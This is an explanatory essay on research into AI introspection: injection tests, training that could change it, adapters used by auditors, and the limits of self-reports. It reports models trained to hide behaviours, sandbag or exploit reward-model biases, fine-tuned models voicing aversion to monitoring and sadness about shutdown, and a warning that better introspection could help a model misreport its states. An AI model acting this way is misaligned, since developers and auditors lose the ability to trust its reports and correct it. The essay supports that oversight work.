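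Shiller's argument is a good reason not to expect a general ability to report inner states, but it is weaker against narrow internal checks. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, so the point about other people's writing matters less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Olmo also acquired some detection ability from ordinary preference data, which the argument gives no reason to expect, although a simple disruption of its answers could explain part of that result. But an internal check can be useful without affecting what a model says about itself, so usefulness is a better reason to expect more checks than to expect better reports.

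The last premise is that present models have introspective ability they don't normally show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that introspection "could be substantially amplified in future models". In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Lindsey describes the original experiments as "kind of on hard mode", partly because Claude had to do all the introspection in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers).

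Unexpressed ability is a reason to expect higher scores from better prompts or a little training, but it gives no reason to expect them from scale. The gain might also not repeat, because a developer can remove a habit of denial only once. Where the gain came from training on injections, the training may have created part of the ability. The premise that models have unexpressed ability therefore supports a forecast that scores will probably rise if developers try to raise them.

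### How developers could change the course

Developers can train a model to deny inner states, affirm them or express uncertainty. Several open models detected more injections after training on answers that affirmed inner states, but such training can have side effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on text that claimed consciousness. The models then expressed preferences that the text never mentioned, including aversion to having their reasoning monitored, sadness about shutdown, and desire for persistent memory and autonomy. They remained cooperative on practical tasks.

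A developer who tried to improve detection by training a model to affirm inner states might get similar results. If the model then objected to monitoring, the objection could be a by-product of learning to sound conscious, and the model's detection score would not help determine whether it was.

Character training, which shapes the assistant's personality, might also affect introspection by giving a model a reason to connect its own states with the assistant's "I", if it has none. Gemma's detection was best when it answered as the assistant in its normal chat format. Lindsey lists as an open question how far models tie internal states to the assistant rather than to other participants in the conversation. Nobody seems to have published an injection test comparing two characters trained from the same base model, one curious about its own workings and the other dismissive of introspection.

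There is little evidence about whether training models to reason at length with reinforcement learning affects introspection. Olmo's final reinforcement learning stage did not improve detection. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, dated 2024, though it discusses later papers) cites work by OpenAI suggesting that larger models with longer written reasoning are easier to monitor. But monitoring means that an outside reader infers something about a model's behavior from its reasoning, which doesn't require the model to have access to its own states.

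Long reasoning could still help introspection, because with each new token the network can again look up activations stored earlier in the conversation. However, once the model has written a guess about its state, its later reports may be based on that text and so fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

Li expects that ordinary post-training won't produce some forms of introspection, such as identifying the circuit behind an answer. Li proposes training models directly to explain themselves, and thinks this could become a standard part of post-training. But the training also changes the model, so an explanation that was correct at the start may be wrong by the end.

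A more basic problem is causal bypass, in which a self-report relies on something correlated with the state it describes rather than on the state itself (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*). For example, a developer might train a model to report an internal confidence signal. The signal is usually low on hard questions, so the model could score well by reporting how hard each question looks.

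Tang and colleagues found that plain supervised training on self-reports leads to this kind of shortcut. They instead alter the internal value during training and teach the model to report the altered value. In the confidence example, this would mean lowering the confidence signal on an easy question, so that a report based on the question alone would be wrong. This method produced more accurate reports of natural and injected signals, particularly on data unlike the training examples.

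Direct training on introspection would probably raise scores faster than a larger base model would. It would also make model generations harder to compare, because a higher score might come from training on the task rather than from greater capability. Developers would need to disclose whether and how they had trained each model for introspection.

### What better introspection would change

Better introspection could make a model's self-reports more informative. Lindsey suggests that models might report their uncertainty accurately, identify flaws in their reasoning and explain their motives. In Transformer's article, Lindsey also argues that it is a safety risk if one part of a model does something dangerous and another part has no information about it.

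Shenoy and colleagues' adapter shows how self-reports could help auditors. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and have been trained not to admit them. An AI investigator identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

In everyday use, a report's value would depend heavily on false positives. The table compares three invented models that each write a million replies, 1,000 of which involve an internal disturbance worth reporting.

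| Detection rate | False positive rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 200 | 100 | 67% |

If the detection rate quadrupled, more than nine in ten reports would still be false, but most would be true if the false positive rate fell a hundredfold. The published injection tests have too few control trials to measure a false positive rate of 0.01%, so even a large rise in detection would not show that the reports are reliable.

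Better introspection could also help a model mislead people. Lindsey warns that such a model might better recognize that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and could learn to hide this by reporting its states selectively or falsely. To misreport selectively, a model needs some information about which states to leave out, so better access to its states would increase its capacity to do this. Whether it used that capacity would depend on its goals and training, which injection tests don't measure.

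Models can conceal their behaviors without becoming better at introspection. Shenoy and colleagues closely examined two AuditBench models, neither of which had admitted its hidden behavior under direct questioning or adversarial prompts. After the researchers trained an adapter on each model to report other behaviors, the models described their hidden behaviors in 8% and 10% of replies.

Lindsey suggests that if models become good at introspection, interpretability researchers may need to focus on building "lie detectors" that check models' self-reports. An adapter could serve as one, since the auditor controls it, but today's adapters make many mistakes. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of replies described some form of deliberate underperformance. When they applied it to comparable models without that training, 15.8% of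 replies did too.

### Reports of motives and feelings

A model that detected 90% of injections with no false positives could still be wrong about why it acts or what it feels. Detection requires only a signal that something is unusual, while explaining a motive requires identifying the cause of an action among everything else happening in the network. Experimenters can also check whether a model detected an injection, because they know whether they made one, but nobody has a known correct answer against which to check a model's report of a motive or feeling that arose naturally.

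Models can give convincing but wrong accounts of their own processing. According to Scientific American, researchers found that Claude did simple math using a process nothing like the one people learn in school. When asked how it had solved a problem, Claude described the school method.

Shenoy and colleagues found a similar gap with motives. They tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model admitted two of its 52 known behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, it never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the goal behind all of these behaviors.

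Reports of feelings are even harder to check. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude sometimes described an injected thought as "overly intense" or claimed an emotional response to it. Lindsey could confirm only that Claude had detected the injection and named the concept, and warns that the other details may be invented. Lindsey adds that the results are not direct evidence about whether models have subjective experience.

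Motives are easier to test because researchers can implant them. For example, they could train two models to flatter users, one to win approval and the other to sell a product. If each model reported its motive correctly, and the report changed when researchers changed the motive but not the behavior, that would be much better evidence than any detection score.
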